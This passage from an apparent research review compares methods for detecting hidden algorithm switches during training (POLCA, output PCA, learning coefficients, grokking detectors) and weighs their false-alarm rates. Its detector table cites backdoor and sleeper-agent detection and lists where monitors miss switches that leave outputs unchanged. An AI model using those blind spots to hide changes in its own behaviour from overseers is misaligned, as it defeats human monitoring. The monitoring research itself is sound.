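Suppose an example's loss has a slope of −3 along one direction and 2 along another, and the weights move by 0.1 along each. The first movement lowers the loss by 0.3 and the second raises it by 0.2. The example's total loss falls by only 0.1, which hides the two larger changes.

For a curve *f* and an interval Δ, step 5 picks the time *t* that maximises

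[*f*(*t* + Δ) − *f*(*t*)] − [*f*(*t*) − *f*(*t* − Δ)]

Kangaslahti and colleagues describe this as the start of a breakthrough. But for a falling loss, the formula as printed picks the point where a drop levels off. If the loss goes 5, 5, 5, 2, 1, 1 and Δ is one step, the drop starts after the third value, but the formula picks the fourth. This hardly matters for a sudden drop, but the formula could date a gradual one too late.

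A cluster has a hidden breakthrough if the average date for its examples comes after the ordinary loss has flattened. Nobody has to say in advance what the examples in a cluster have in common, but the method assumes that important changes follow straight directions along which the loss curves sharply. It can be used only after training, because it takes those directions from the whole run.

### Recovering carrying in addition

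Kangaslahti and colleagues tested POLCA on a three-layer transformer that learned to add three-digit numbers. They tracked its loss on 5,000 output digits from 1,250 sums. Some sums require carrying. In 347 + 285, the ones digits add up to 12, so the network has to carry a 1 into the tens.

Clustering the ordinary loss curves largely separated the digits by position, because the network learned the ones, tens, hundreds and thousands at different rates. It did not separate the digits that needed a carry from those that didn't. POLCA recovered both distinctions. The table gives the share of digits needing a carry in the purest cluster that each method found, and the share of clusters with a breakthrough after step 1,000, when the ordinary loss had flattened:

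| Curves clustered | Carries in purest cluster | Clusters with a hidden breakthrough |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary loss | 51.4% | 0% |
| Change in ordinary loss | 52.4% | 0% |
| Loss split by individual weights | 79.2% | 1.9% |
| POLCA with random directions | 90.2% | 3.1% |
| POLCA with high-curvature directions | 97.3% | 35.5% |

If the digits are random, a carry into the tens happens 45 percent of the time and a carry into the hundreds 49.5 percent, so the purest cluster from the ordinary loss was barely better than chance. POLCA's purest cluster also contained 73.6 percent of the digits that needed a carry, not counting outliers.

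The comparison favours POLCA because it clusters the examples once for each of up to 50 directions, and the table reports only the best cluster. Clustering along the same number of random directions reached 90.2 percent purity, so most of the gain in purity doesn't depend on curvature. Using high-curvature directions affected the number of late breakthroughs much more than it affected purity.

Kangaslahti and colleagues also chose their clustering settings and their type of direction partly because they worked well on this task, where the right answer was known. A researcher looking for an unknown skill could not tune the method that way. The formula also returns a date for every curve, even curves with no sharp drop, so 35.5 percent is not a detection rate.

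### Grammar in a small language model

The second test used a transformer with 40 million weights, trained to predict Wikipedia text. The researchers had no list of the skills it should acquire, so they could not calculate purity as they had for carrying. Instead, they labelled clusters by part of speech. A label counted as simple if one or two parts of speech covered at least 70 percent of a cluster, either for the predicted word or for one of the three words before it.

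They began with 30 directions and discarded four along which the average loss rose. At least one cluster had a simple label in 22 of the remaining 26 directions. One cluster consisted of the words "to" and "from" after the first clause of a sentence. Clusters based on the ordinary loss showed breakthroughs only very early in training.

These results suggest that POLCA finds more than noise, but they are weaker evidence than the addition results. Nouns are so common that some random groups of words might also get a simple label, and Kangaslahti and colleagues give no baseline for random groups. They refined the labels by reading the ten examples closest to each cluster's centre, so the labels may depend partly on their judgement. The labels could also miss real skills that parts of speech don't describe.

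### Why a breakthrough need not be a replacement

A network that learns to carry in addition gains a new ability, but it may go on adding individual digits exactly as before. Loss can also drop when a network finishes learning an algorithm that has been forming for some time. Gopalani and Hu, in *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?*, found that small transformers often develop an interpretable partial solution before their performance suddenly improves.

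*Quiet feature learning in algorithmic tasks* reports that features representing intermediate steps of a computation can form well before the task loss falls. Removing individual features harmed performance, so the network relied on them. A method that dates changes by the loss would date these too late.

A replacement may also cause no drop in loss. Once a network answers an example correctly and confidently, the slope of that example's loss is close to zero in every direction. POLCA multiplies movement by slope, so the projected loss would hardly change even if the weights moved a long way. POLCA is therefore poorly suited to detecting a switch on examples the network has already mastered.

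POLCA's filters may remove further evidence. The researchers discarded directions along which the average loss rose, then removed, for each remaining direction, every example whose projected loss rose. On average, this second filter excluded 2,361 of the 5,000 digits and 6,656 of the 12,600 words. If a network dismantled an old algorithm, the loss on examples that had depended on it would probably rise along some direction, and the filter would exclude those examples.

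One result hints at what the method could find without this filter. Along one direction, a cluster of phrases that rename a noun, such as "a doctor" in "my brother, a doctor, called", moved the opposite way from a cluster of similar-looking phrases, such as items in a list. The network may have been gaining one rule at the expense of another, but nobody has traced the circuits to check.

### Two ways to solve a regression problem

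In linear regression, researchers can write down exactly the two solutions that a network switches between. Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers*, trained transformers on sequences of 16 examples. Each example pairs an input *x*, a list of eight numbers, with an output *y*, which is the sum of those numbers weighted by eight hidden coefficients, plus some noise. The coefficients define a task and stay the same throughout a sequence. The network has to predict each *y* from its *x* and the earlier examples.

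The training sequences use a fixed set of *M* tasks, and *M* is the task diversity. Work by Raventós and co-workers in 2023 had identified two ways to make predictions:

- **Ridge regression** estimates the coefficients from the examples alone, with a slight bias towards zero. If the rows of *X* are the earlier inputs, *Y* holds their outputs and σ² is the variance of the noise, the estimate is (*X*ᵀ*X* + σ²*I*)⁻¹*X*ᵀ*Y*, where *I* is the identity matrix.
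- **The memorised-task predictor** compares the examples with every training task. If a task's total squared error on the earlier examples is *E*, the task gets a weight proportional to e^(−*E*/2σ²). The estimate is the weighted average of the training tasks.

A version with one coefficient shows how they differ. Suppose that the training tasks are 2 and −1, the noise variance is 0.125 and the network has seen one example with *x* = 1:

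| True coefficient | Output seen | Ridge estimate | Memorised-task estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (a training task) | 1.9 | 1.69 | 2.00 |
| 0.8 (an unfamiliar task) | 0.8 | 0.71 | 2.00 |

Memorisation always gives the lowest expected loss on the training tasks because it corrects for the noise, but it fails badly on unfamiliar tasks. Its advantage over ridge regression on the training tasks shrinks as *M* grows, so a switch from ridge to memorisation has less effect on the training loss, even though it worsens performance on unfamiliar tasks.

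Panwar, Ahuja and Goyal (2023) first reported this reversal in *In-Context Learning through the Bayesian Prism* and called it "forgetting". It happened in their networks when *M* was between 128 and 2,048. Carroll and colleagues studied it in 24 two-layer transformers with the same starting weights. They varied *M* from 1 to 32,768 and gave one network a fresh task every time.

With up to four training tasks, the loss on unfamiliar tasks was lowest almost at the start. With 16 to 128 tasks, it fell towards the loss of ridge regression and then rose to that of the memorised-task predictor. The rise began later when there were more tasks, at about step 2,570 for 16 tasks and step 14,700 for 128. With 6 or 8 tasks the loss fell only partway, and with 182 or 256 it rose only partway. With 362 or more, the networks stayed close to ridge regression until training ended at step 150,000.

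Every loss curve has a lowest point, so the step at which it occurs does not by itself show that the network changed algorithm. With 362 tasks, the network reached its lowest loss at step 28,300 but never switched to memorisation. A detector would also need a rule for how large the later rise in loss must be.

### Measuring the distance to named predictors

The most direct test is to compare the network's predictions with those of each predictor. When Carroll and colleagues did this at the end of training, the predictions of networks trained on up to 128 tasks were close to those of the memorised-task predictor, and the predictions of networks trained on 362 or more were close to those of ridge regression. Networks trained on 182 and 256 tasks were between the two.

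Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, combine the two distances into one number. If *d*(*h*, *G*) is the distance from the network to the general predictor, *d*(*h*, *M*) the distance to the memorising one and *d*(*G*, *M*) the distance between them, then

relative distance = ½ + [*d*(*h*, *G*) − *d*(*h*, *M*)] / 2*d*(*G*, *M*)

The result is 0 if the network matches the general predictor and 1 if it matches the memorising predictor. Wurgaft and colleagues found clear regions where networks matched each predictor, in linear regression and two other tasks.

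This measure is hypothesis-driven and can hide an unexpected algorithm. Suppose the two predictors are 10 units apart. A network halfway between them is 5 units from each and scores 0.5, but so does a network that is 50 units from each because it does something completely different. A monitor should keep the separate distances, which would distinguish these cases. A large distance from both predictors would suggest an unknown algorithm, or possibly just a network that hasn't yet learned the task.

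### Finding the switch from outputs alone

Carroll and colleagues also looked for the switch with a method that used no information about either predictor. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the directions along which a large set of measurements varies most. The first component captures as much of the variation as a single direction can, and each later component captures as much as possible of what remains.

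For **joint trajectory PCA**, the researchers ran every checkpoint on the same 512 sequences. Each sequence gives 16 predictions, so each checkpoint is represented by a list of 8,192 numbers. They applied PCA to 2,203 checkpoints from each of the 24 networks together, then plotted each network's path along the leading components.

The first component followed the loss on the test sequences and roughly tracked training progress. The second followed the difference between ridge regression and memorisation. Networks trained on few tasks went directly to the point for the memorised-task predictor. As the number of tasks, *M*, increased, the paths bent further towards ridge regression before turning back. With 362 or more tasks, they went to the ridge regression point and stayed there. The researchers added the points for the two predictors only after calculating the components.

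All 512 sequences came from a single task that was in every network's training set, so the analysis detected the switch without using unfamiliar tasks. This was possible because the two predictors disagree most when they have seen few examples. The third to fifth predictions in each sequence contributed most to the second component. If the researchers had recorded only the last prediction, they might have missed the change.

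### Turning points that mean nothing

PCA can produce smooth paths with turning points even from random movement. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein (2018), in *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training*, prove this for a long random walk in a space with very many dimensions. The *k*th component accounts for 6/(π²*k*²) of the variance, about 61 percent for the first component and 15 percent for the second. After *t* steps of an *n*-step walk, the position along the *k*th component is proportional to cos(π*kt*/*n*). The walk therefore moves in one direction along the second component for the first half of its steps and back in the second half.

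Someone who saw this curve in a training run could easily conclude that the network had approached one solution and then left it for another. A large share of variance in the first few components isn't good evidence of a transition either. The first two components captured 76 percent of the variance for a single random walk, but only 27.5 percent across all of Carroll and colleagues' networks.

Carroll and colleagues knew about this problem and treated the turning points as meaningful only because they coincided with the lowest loss on unfamiliar tasks. The way the paths changed with *M* is further evidence that the turning points are meaningful, because an artefact of the method alone would not explain why only some networks turned away from ridge regression. But the results also depended on the choice of checkpoints. Evenly spaced checkpoints gave quite different curves from a set with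 extra checkpoints early in training.

### Could anyone have interpreted the components without the predictors?

Without either formula, a researcher could have seen that networks with intermediate task diversity took a detour and that it mostly affected early predictions. Testing the networks on new tasks would have shown that they generalised best near the turning point. These observations would have justified looking for a switch and suggested that the networks had become more specialised.

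Carroll and colleagues needed the formulas to identify ridge regression and the weighted average of memorised tasks as the predictors the networks were approaching. The plot alone would not have been enough, because a point on it does not describe an algorithm. The first two components also leave out most of the variation, so two quite different predictors could appear close together.

The choice of networks also supplied part of the hypothesis. The researchers varied the number of tasks, which gave them some networks that memorised and others that generalised, so this difference was likely to be a major source of variation. Someone monitoring a single run would not have this contrast, so the same switch might appear in a later component, or its turning point might look just like the one a random walk produces.

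### What the learning coefficient adds

The LLC measures how degenerate a solution is, using the loss around the network's weights rather than the network's predictions. Based on the trade-off between loss and complexity, Carroll and colleagues expected intermediate networks to approach ridge regression, the simpler solution, before moving to memorisation.

Estimates at the end of training partly supported them. Among networks that memorised, the LLC increased with the number of tasks and exceeded the value for ridge regression near the task diversity where the temporary ridge stage began. Above 32 tasks it unexpectedly levelled off, which may mean the networks only partly approximated the memorised-task predictor.

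The LLC was less reliable at marking the switch during training. It spiked near the turning point in some networks at the lower end of the intermediate range. Towards the upper end, the spike was weaker or absent, although the LLC stayed somewhat higher than in the network that got fresh tasks. In those networks, the switch happened at around the same time as a fall in the LLC that affected every run, which could have hidden any increase.

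The network with fresh tasks is a useful comparison because it had no fixed set of tasks to memorise. Its LLC still rose and fell considerably, so an alarm for any large change would have sounded there too. Someone who monitored just one network would have no such baseline to subtract. The table compares the measures:

| Training tasks | Loss on unfamiliar tasks | Final predictions | Path in the output components | LLC during training |
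|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16–128 | Falls, then rises | Close to memorised tasks | Bends towards ridge, then away | Spikes in some networks with fewer tasks, unclear with more |
| 182 and 256 | Falls, then partly rises | Between the two | Ends between the two | Little or no spike |
| 362 or more | Falls without a comparable rise | Close to ridge | Goes to ridge and stays | Close to the network with fresh tasks |

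The first three measures agree throughout, but they all depend on the network's predictions, so their agreement is not independent confirmation. Only the LLC measures how the loss behaves near the network's weights, and it gave no clear signal for some networks whose predictions had plainly changed.

### Did one algorithm replace another?

Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence is mainly behavioural and that the networks may not implement either predictor faithfully. Wurgaft and colleagues predicted the outputs of similar transformers almost perfectly by modelling them as a weighted average of the two predictors' outputs, with the weights shifting during training. On this account, the change is gradual, like the shift from copying to recall that Singh and colleagues observed.

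*You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning* (Turnbull and Simon, 2026) questions whether the change requires two competing mechanisms. It shows mathematically that ridge regression is approximately a simplified version of the memorising solution. Ridge regression uses little more than the average and spread of the training tasks, while memorisation also uses finer details of their distribution. A model can learn the simple part first, generalise well for a time, and then get worse on unfamiliar tasks as it learns the details.

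The same sequence appeared in models whose internal features stay fixed during training, so these models could not have replaced one learned circuit with another. Transformers trained on 256 tasks kept generalising throughout training when the tasks were adjusted to remove their kurtosis, a statistic that describes how heavy a distribution's tails are. Transformers trained on 256 ordinary tasks went on to memorise. This result fits the theory but doesn't show what circuits the transformers used.

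In a closely related task, the mechanism clearly did change. In *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026) trained two-layer transformers on sequences in which each item was one of ten states and the probability of the next state depended only on the current one. Each sequence followed one of a fixed number of sets of these probabilities. When that number was intermediate, the network first generalised to new sets and later memorised the sets in its training data, much like the regression transformers.

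Gibson and colleagues then traced the circuits by replacing the signal along each internal connection with its average and measuring how much the output changed. The generalising network used an induction circuit. In the memorising network, the second attention layer instead gathered information from the whole sequence to identify which set of probabilities applied, and later components retrieved those probabilities from the weights. The output histories look similar in both tasks, so they can't show whether the regression transformers also replaced a circuit or only refined the function they had learned.

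## How do the false-positive and false-negative rates compare?

No published study appears to have scored hypothesis-driven and hypothesis-free detectors on the same labelled silent switches, so nobody can say which kind makes fewer errors. The closest comparisons use events that are easier to label, such as when a network starts to generalise or suddenly loses something it had learned.

### The closest comparisons

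Mehendale and Chopra (2026), in *Subspace Crystallization in Grokking*, applied both kinds of measure to the same networks. They trained one-layer transformers to add modulo 97. Of these, 29 grokked, and seven memorised their training data but had not generalised when training ended, which makes them rough negative controls. This is when each measure changed in the networks that grokked, relative to the step at which test accuracy reached 95 percent:

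| Measure | Needs the Fourier algorithm? | Average timing |
|---|---|---|
| Restricted loss, halfway down | Yes | 1,966 steps before |
| Excluded loss, halfway up | Yes | 1,026 steps before |
| Number of weight directions that the outputs depend on, halfway down | No | 740–960 steps before, in three of four weight matrices |
| Effective rank of one weight matrix, falling fastest | No | 905 steps after |

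The hypothesis-driven measures moved earlier, but these timings come only from networks that grokked, so they do not give a false-positive rate. Mehendale and Chopra looked for false alarms with another measure based on the known algorithm, which scores how closely the weights follow single waves. It raised an alarm before nearly every case of grokking, but also in all seven networks that never grokked. Some of those seven might have grokked with more training, which would make the alarm early rather than false. But the measure also raised an alarm in all five of the other networks trained on random labels, which had nothing to generalise however long they trained.

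Effective rank separated the two groups better, falling by about 60 percent in the networks that grokked and by 15 to 23 percent in those that did not. In this experiment, the hypothesis-free measure was more specific but mostly too late to give a warning.

*Improving Signals, Declining Encoder* (Kakati, 2026) gives the clearest numerical contrast, although the event it studied was not an algorithm switch. Kakati trained image encoders on synthetic pictures generated from three known quantities, two for shape and one for energy, and measured at each checkpoint how well a simple readout could recover these quantities from the encoder's features. In many runs the readout suddenly got worse and stayed worse while the training loss kept falling.

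Kakati then applied standard alarm rules to signals that anyone could compute without knowing the three quantities. An alarm counted as correct if it came within ten epochs of the decline:

| Signal | Declines caught, out of 26 | False alarms, out of 13 runs without a decline |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated dimension of the features | 9 | 6 or 7 |
| How quickly the features' variance falls off across directions | 9 | 5 |
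| How close the encoder's outputs are to a normal distribution | 9 | 2 |
| LiDAR, using knowledge of the three quantities | 23–25 | 0 or 1 |

LiDAR measures how evenly the differences between groups of images are spread across feature directions. Its standard form caught at most three declines. The successful version used groups of images with the same energy but different shapes, which requires knowing what energy and shape are. Kakati had built those groups by mistake. The comparison favors the general signals, because each 9 is the best result from several variants and alarm rules, picked after the fact.

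A correct hypothesis can still produce many false positives. In *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, Howe (2026) tried to predict when small transformers would develop an induction circuit, using an alarm triggered by the appearance of an attention head that looks at the previous word. The alarm went off before the circuit's behaviour appeared in all 30 test runs. It did not go off in ten runs on text without repetition, from which a model cannot learn induction.

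Howe then designed an artificial language in which looking at the previous word is useful even without induction. This time the alarm went off in all ten runs in which induction could not develop. It had correctly detected the head that looks at the previous word, but in this language that head can form without the induction circuit. Requiring a behavioural sign of copying at the same checkpoint removed all ten false alarms.

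In separate grokking experiments, Howe tested a hypothesis-free probe that had seemed to give 34,200 steps of warning before generalisation. It failed on new runs, largely because it had been responding to Howe's interventions in training rather than to signs of upcoming generalisation.

### Why published rates cannot be set side by side

Studies count errors in different units. Howe counts runs with a false alarm, and Kakati counts declines caught within a time window. The backdoor test of tensor similarity measured the size of a break (0.24) at a boundary the researchers already knew. The crosscoder figures give the fraction of flagged features that turned out to be shared. These figures can't be converted into one another without the original data.

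Even within a single study, the rate depends heavily on the threshold. Wang, Ying and Kanamori (2026), in *Distributional Spectral Diagnostics for Localizing Grokking Transitions*, track how confident a network is in the right answers to 100 fixed training examples. They fit a simple linear model to the way these confidences change over a short stretch of training, and raise an alarm when the model fits much worse than usual. They tested three alarm rules on five runs that grokked and twelve that did not:

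| Alarm when the error reaches | Grokking runs caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 5 times the run's baseline | 5 of 5 | 11 of 12 |
| 10 times the baseline, in two successive windows | 4 of 5 | 6 of 12 |
| 20 times the baseline | 2 of 5 | 3 of 12 |

With so few runs, 6 false alarms out of 12 is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 21 to 79 percent. On another set of random seeds, the middle rule raised almost no alarms and detected no changes.

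How each run is summarised matters as much. A common measure of a detector is the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen grokking run above a randomly chosen run without grokking, where 0.5 is guessing. Wang and colleagues report about 0.93 for their detector under its own scoring method. On another pool of runs, scoring each run by its largest error gave 0.41, while using just the size of the weights gave 0.98.

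Other studies set thresholds differently. *Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry* (2026) requires a signal to exceed both ten times its starting level and an absolute floor of 20. In *ILDR* (2026), one baseline raises an alarm when a smoothed gradient drops below half its step-3,000 value. Studies also differ in the event they try to detect. They define grokking variously as 95 percent test accuracy, 99 percent, or 98 percent on three evaluations in a row. *Late-Stage Generalization Collapse in Grokking* (2026) instead compares diagnostics for when a network that has grokked later loses its ability to generalise.

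The same measure can also behave differently in different networks. Truong (2026), in *At-Grok Is Not Converged*, found that the effective rank of the embedding often kept falling for 10,000 steps or more after grokking. In one type of network, measuring it at the moment of grokking gave values three to five times too high. Adding only a normalisation layer to a transformer reduced the share of the fall completed by grokking from 87 to 25 percent. A detector's apparent lead or delay therefore depends on the architecture as well as the detector.

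Two hypothesis-free scores can give conflicting results for the same networks. Mehendale and Chopra rotated one trained network's hidden activations and fed them into another's output layer. The combined network got 95.8 percent of held-out sums right, compared with 1.4 percent when the activations came from a network that had learned multiplication. This suggests the networks had learned the same solution in different coordinates. But their average CKA was 0.096, about the same as between a trained network and its own random starting point (0.089).

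Many studies also lack suitable negative controls. In *Learned Structure Shows Up Earlier in the Task's Own Basis*, all 179 runs that grokked had memorised their training data first. A detector that only reported memorisation would therefore have preceded grokking every time, and it would have looked perfect without runs that memorise but never grok. The choice of control also affects the detection threshold. On one task, 5 percent of random-noise controls exceeded 0.08, while 5 percent of untrained networks exceeded 0.40, so a detector with a threshold based on noise could raise a false alarm before training began.

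### Why a general test is less sensitive

Basic statistics gives a reason to expect a trade-off between sensitivity to a known change and coverage of unknown ones. The following hypothetical numbers illustrate it.

Suppose a researcher records 100 independent quantities at each checkpoint. Without a switch of algorithm, each varies around zero with a standard deviation of 1. A switch raises one of them by 3. The researcher will accept a false alarm in 5 percent of comparisons where no switch occurred.

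A targeted test measures one quantity and raises an alarm if it exceeds 1.645. If the switch shifts that quantity, the test catches the switch about 91 percent of the time. If a different quantity shifts instead, the test raises an alarm 5 percent of the time, the same rate as when nothing has changed.

A general chi-squared test squares all 100 quantities, adds them up and raises an alarm if the total exceeds 124.3. Without a switch, the total averages 100 with a standard deviation of about 14. The switch raises the average by only 9, which is small compared with that variation, so the test detects it about 16 percent of the time. This rate is the same whichever quantity shifts. To detect 91 percent of switches, the test would need the quantity to shift by about 7 of its own standard deviations.

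A library of known algorithms corresponds to testing all 100 quantities one at a time, with a stricter threshold of 3.29 to keep the overall false-alarm rate near 5 percent. The last column below is for a shift of the same total size spread evenly, so that every quantity rises by 0.3:

| Test | Expected quantity shifts | Another quantity shifts | Shift spread evenly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aimed at one quantity | 91% | 5% | 9% |
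| Each quantity in turn | 42% | 42% | 13% |
| All quantities together | 16% | 16% | 16% |

The library does well if the change matches one of its entries, but the general test is slightly better if the change matches none of them.

A targeted test can work with an imperfect hypothesis. If the test's direction is 60 degrees away from the real shift, it still detects 44 percent of switches. Its detection rate falls to that of the general test only at about 77 degrees. But in 100 dimensions, two directions chosen at random are usually close to perpendicular, so a guess unrelated to the switch is nearly useless.

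Trained networks show a similar increase in false negatives. In the 60 multiplication networks of *Learned Structure Shows Up Earlier in the Task's Own Basis*, all of which had learned the task, the measure failed to reach a sustained threshold in 1 network when the numbers were in the order suited to multiplication, 13 when they were in ordinary counting order and 19 when they were in random orders.

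The analogy is inexact because the chi-squared test has some sensitivity to every shift, while tensor similarity has none to a switch that leaves the function unchanged. The example also assumes that nothing moves without a switch, but in real training the weights and activations keep drifting. Both tests are set to a 5 percent false-alarm rate, which researchers can do only if they know how the measure behaves without a switch. Howe's head detector raised false alarms in every run in the new language because the measure's behaviour without a switch had changed.

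Real switches may also be large. Grokking reorganises much of the network, and either kind of detector could easily detect a change that big. A general detector's disadvantage should matter most for small changes confined to a few components, such as the attention head's change of role in a sorting network, which did not show up in the network's LLC.

### Rare switches and false alarms

Even a detector with good error rates can produce mostly false alarms if switches are rare. Suppose that a training run has 1,000 intervals between checkpoints and that five of them contain a switch. A detector catches 90 percent of switches and raises a false alarm in 5 percent of the other intervals:

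| | Intervals | Alarms |
|---|---|---|
| With a switch | 5 | 4 or 5 |
| Without a switch | 995 | about 50 |

About one alarm in 12 is real. For half the alarms to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.45 percent, or one interval in 220. If the false-alarm rate per interval stayed the same, saving checkpoints twice as often would roughly double the false alarms without adding any switches.

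It matters whether a false-alarm rate is measured per run or per interval. If the 1,000 intervals in a run were independent, a rate of 5 percent per run would require a rate of about 1 in 20,000 per interval, and a rate of 5 percent per interval would make at least one false alarm in the run almost certain. In practice, successive intervals are not independent, so a slow drift might produce a cluster of alarms that a researcher could investigate together.

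Requiring two detectors to agree helps if their errors are unrelated. With two detectors like the one above, there would be about four true alarms and two or three false ones. But detectors that respond to the same drift would make the same mistakes, so a second similarity score might add little to the first. Howe's combination worked because it paired an internal sign with a behavioural one.

### What each detector has caught and missed

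The next table sorts the evidence by whether a switch shows up in the outputs on ordinary held-out examples, only on unusual inputs, or not at all.

| Detector | Held-out case | Unusual-input case | Same-output case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted and excluded loss | Caught, by experiment: both moved while ordinary losses were flat for 8,000 epochs | Unknown | Possible miss, by argument: restricted loss could stay level from clock to pizza |
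| Gradient symmetricity | Unknown | Unknown | Caught, by experiment on finished networks: 0.33 for clock, 0.99 for pizza |
| LLC | Caught, by experiment: fell on average as 100 networks grokked | Mixed, by experiment: spiked in only some regression networks that switched | Unknown: fell while an agent's policy stayed the same, but the cause is unclear |
| CKA | Unknown | Unknown | Possible miss, by argument: 1 for embeddings that keep their circles |
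| Congruity | Unknown | Unknown | Caught, by experiment on compiled networks: 0.01 between sorting and counting |
| Tensor similarity | Caught, by experiment: three blocks in modular addition | Caught, by experiment: a break of 0.24 for a backdoor | Missed, by argument: always 1 if the function is the same |
| Feature comparisons | Unknown | Caught, by experiment: 12 percent of the features selected in a sleeper agent were relevant | Possible miss, by argument: the features can stay while their use changes |
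| POLCA | Unknown | Unknown | Missed, by argument: the loss barely responds on mastered examples |
| PCA of outputs | Unknown | Caught, by experiment: regression networks turned from ridge to memorisation | Missed, by argument: the outputs do not change |

Nearly half the cells are unknown, and no detector has succeeded experimentally in all three columns. The two successes in the same-output column come from comparisons of separate, finished networks. They show that the scores can distinguish between procedures, but not that either score would identify when the procedure changes during a training run.

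A success in this table is also much weaker evidence than an error rate, because it usually means that a measure changed when researchers knew something had happened.

### Designing a fair test

A fair test would start with changes of algorithm that researchers cause deliberately, so that the right answer is known without relying on the detectors being tested. The compiled sorting and counting networks of Sun and Toneva are a useful start, but a test also needs checkpoints from before and after a change. Researchers could get these by training a network to recognise permutations with an extra loss term that requires the intermediate steps of sorting, then replacing that term with one that requires the steps of counting repeats. The network's answers would stay correct throughout. Researchers would have to intervene on the network to confirm that it used the required steps both before and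 after the change, since it might compute them without relying on them.

When the extra loss term changes, a detector might respond to the new training signal rather than to the new algorithm, as Howe's probe did. Some control runs should therefore change that term just as abruptly without requiring a new algorithm, for example by making the network report the same sorting steps in a different code.

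The test would need two other kinds of control: equivalent reparametrisations and periods of uneventful training. Equivalent reparametrisations, such as rescaling or duplicating neurons, change the weights but keep the procedure. Researchers can make thousands of them without any training, and an alarm on one is a false positive at the level of procedures. Uneventful training shows how much a score drifts when the algorithm stays the same. It is harder to obtain, because someone has to check that the algorithm didn't change during that period. A flat performance curve isn't enough to establish this, as shown by the drop in LLC in an agent whose policy hardly changed.

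A small number of controls is weak evidence that a detector's false-alarm rate is low. Howe's combined rule raised no false alarms in ten runs of the new language, but a detector with a true false-alarm rate of 26 percent would also raise none in ten runs about one time in 20. Showing with 95 percent confidence that the rate is below 5 percent would take 59 independent controls with no alarms, and showing that it is below 1 percent would take 299. Checkpoints from the same run are not independent, so these are counts of runs with different random seeds.

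Researchers should set thresholds before seeing the test runs, choosing them so that all detectors have the same false-alarm rate on a separate set of controls. Howe came close to this by publishing a forecasting rule and then scoring it once on new runs. The induction behaviour appeared within the predicted interval in 10 of 10 runs with a wider network and sparser repetition, and in 9 of 10 with a new artificial language. But the rule assumed a fixed number of steps between the alarm and the event, and halving the learning rate more than doubled the actual gap, so a threshold or time window that works in one setting needs to be tested again in another.

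The test should report detection rates separately for expected and unexpected switches. Some of the planted algorithms should therefore be unknown to the people who build the detectors. A progress measure for sorting might do very well on switches to sorting and fail on all others, and an average over both groups would mostly reflect how many of each the organisers had included. The test should also allow a detector to return no verdict. Truong's audit of effective rank returns no verdict when training ends too early to show whether the measure has settled, and it comes with nine artificial cases that check the reason for each verdict.

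### Measuring ordinary variation

A detector also needs a baseline for how much two networks diverge after starting from the same checkpoint. *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence* (Truong, 2026) measured such a baseline for a one-layer transformer learning modular addition. It treats two checkpoints as the same training state if they respond alike when training continues under the same disturbance.

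Truong took 114 checkpoints from 20 new runs and continued each one three times, with different batches of training data. Each continuation had two branches with identical batches. One branch had its weight decay tripled for 200 steps, and the response was the resulting difference in the logarithm of the test loss after 500 steps. Truong then calculated

ρ = variance between checkpoints / (variance between checkpoints + variance between continuations)

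Results varied much less between repeats from one checkpoint (variance 0.0094) than between checkpoints (0.1334), so ρ was 0.934. It fell to 0.59 after 1,000 steps and 0.53 after 2,000 because the continuations had diverged.

The same design could calibrate a switch detector. A researcher would continue training from one checkpoint several times and calculate the detector's score between the continuations. A score between two successive checkpoints would count as unusual only if it exceeded most of these baseline scores. The falling values of ρ suggest that the continuations should run for as many training steps as separate the two checkpoints, since a baseline from shorter runs would make ordinary long-term drift look like a switch. If a switch were due soon after the starting checkpoint, all the continuations might go through it, so researchers would still need control runs in which no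 switch occurs.

The study also shows how a detector can seem informative when it isn't. Truong calculated 15 general descriptors of each checkpoint's weights, activations and gradients. Within a run, adding these descriptors to weight norm and loss improved predictions of the response. Truong then used them to find checkpoints in other runs that would respond similarly, and the matches improved by 16.1 percent.

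To check this, Truong made placebo descriptors that kept each descriptor's relationship with weight norm and loss but shuffled the rest of its content between runs. The placebos improved the matches by a median of 12.9 percent, and 30 percent of them did at least as well as the real descriptors. Truong also added an artificial signal to the descriptors. The test detected it reliably only when it was nearly eight times as strong as the signal measured in the real descriptors, so the test could have missed a weaker real effect.

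Weight norm and loss predicted a median of 94 percent of the variation in five descriptors based on the Fourier algorithm, compared with 89 to 92 percent for the three general groups. These figures are not detection rates, and similar responses do not prove that two checkpoints run the same algorithm. But a fair test should include weight norm and loss as separate detectors, because a more complicated measure may add little information beyond them.

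## Could either kind catch an unexpected replacement in a large model?

Most of the comparisons above use small networks and changes that researchers expected. In a large language model, nobody has a list of all the algorithms that might form, and a replacement might involve only a few of hundreds of components. The result closest to detecting an unexpected replacement comes from a much smaller model, a two-layer transformer with about 3 million weights, whose training Hoogland and colleagues divided into five stages.

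### The multigram circuit

Language models process text as tokens, which are words, word fragments, spaces and punctuation marks. A multigram is a common sequence of tokens, usually three or four long, that may have other text between them, such as "more … than". A single attention head can learn simple multigrams. In *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient*, Wang, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) suspected that complex multigrams would require heads in both layers to work together, displacing some of what the heads had already memorised.

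They looked for the displacement with refined LLCs, which measure how tightly the loss constrains one part of a network. They made two estimates for each of the 16 heads, one using ordinary text and the other using a loss that measured how far the network's predictions were from those of a one-layer transformer. A one-layer transformer can predict simple multigrams but has no second layer to pass information to, so the second estimate roughly shows how much information a head holds about simple multigrams.

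The two estimates were similar early in training and diverged around the third stage, between steps 6,500 and 8,500. In several heads, the estimate for simple multigrams fell sharply relative to the estimate on ordinary text. Some of these falls were easy to explain, because the heads had first predicted simple multigrams and later took on known roles, such as induction. But the researchers had not expected the same fall in a group of first-layer heads, because deleting those heads harmed multigram predictions throughout training.

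They followed up with three kinds of evidence:

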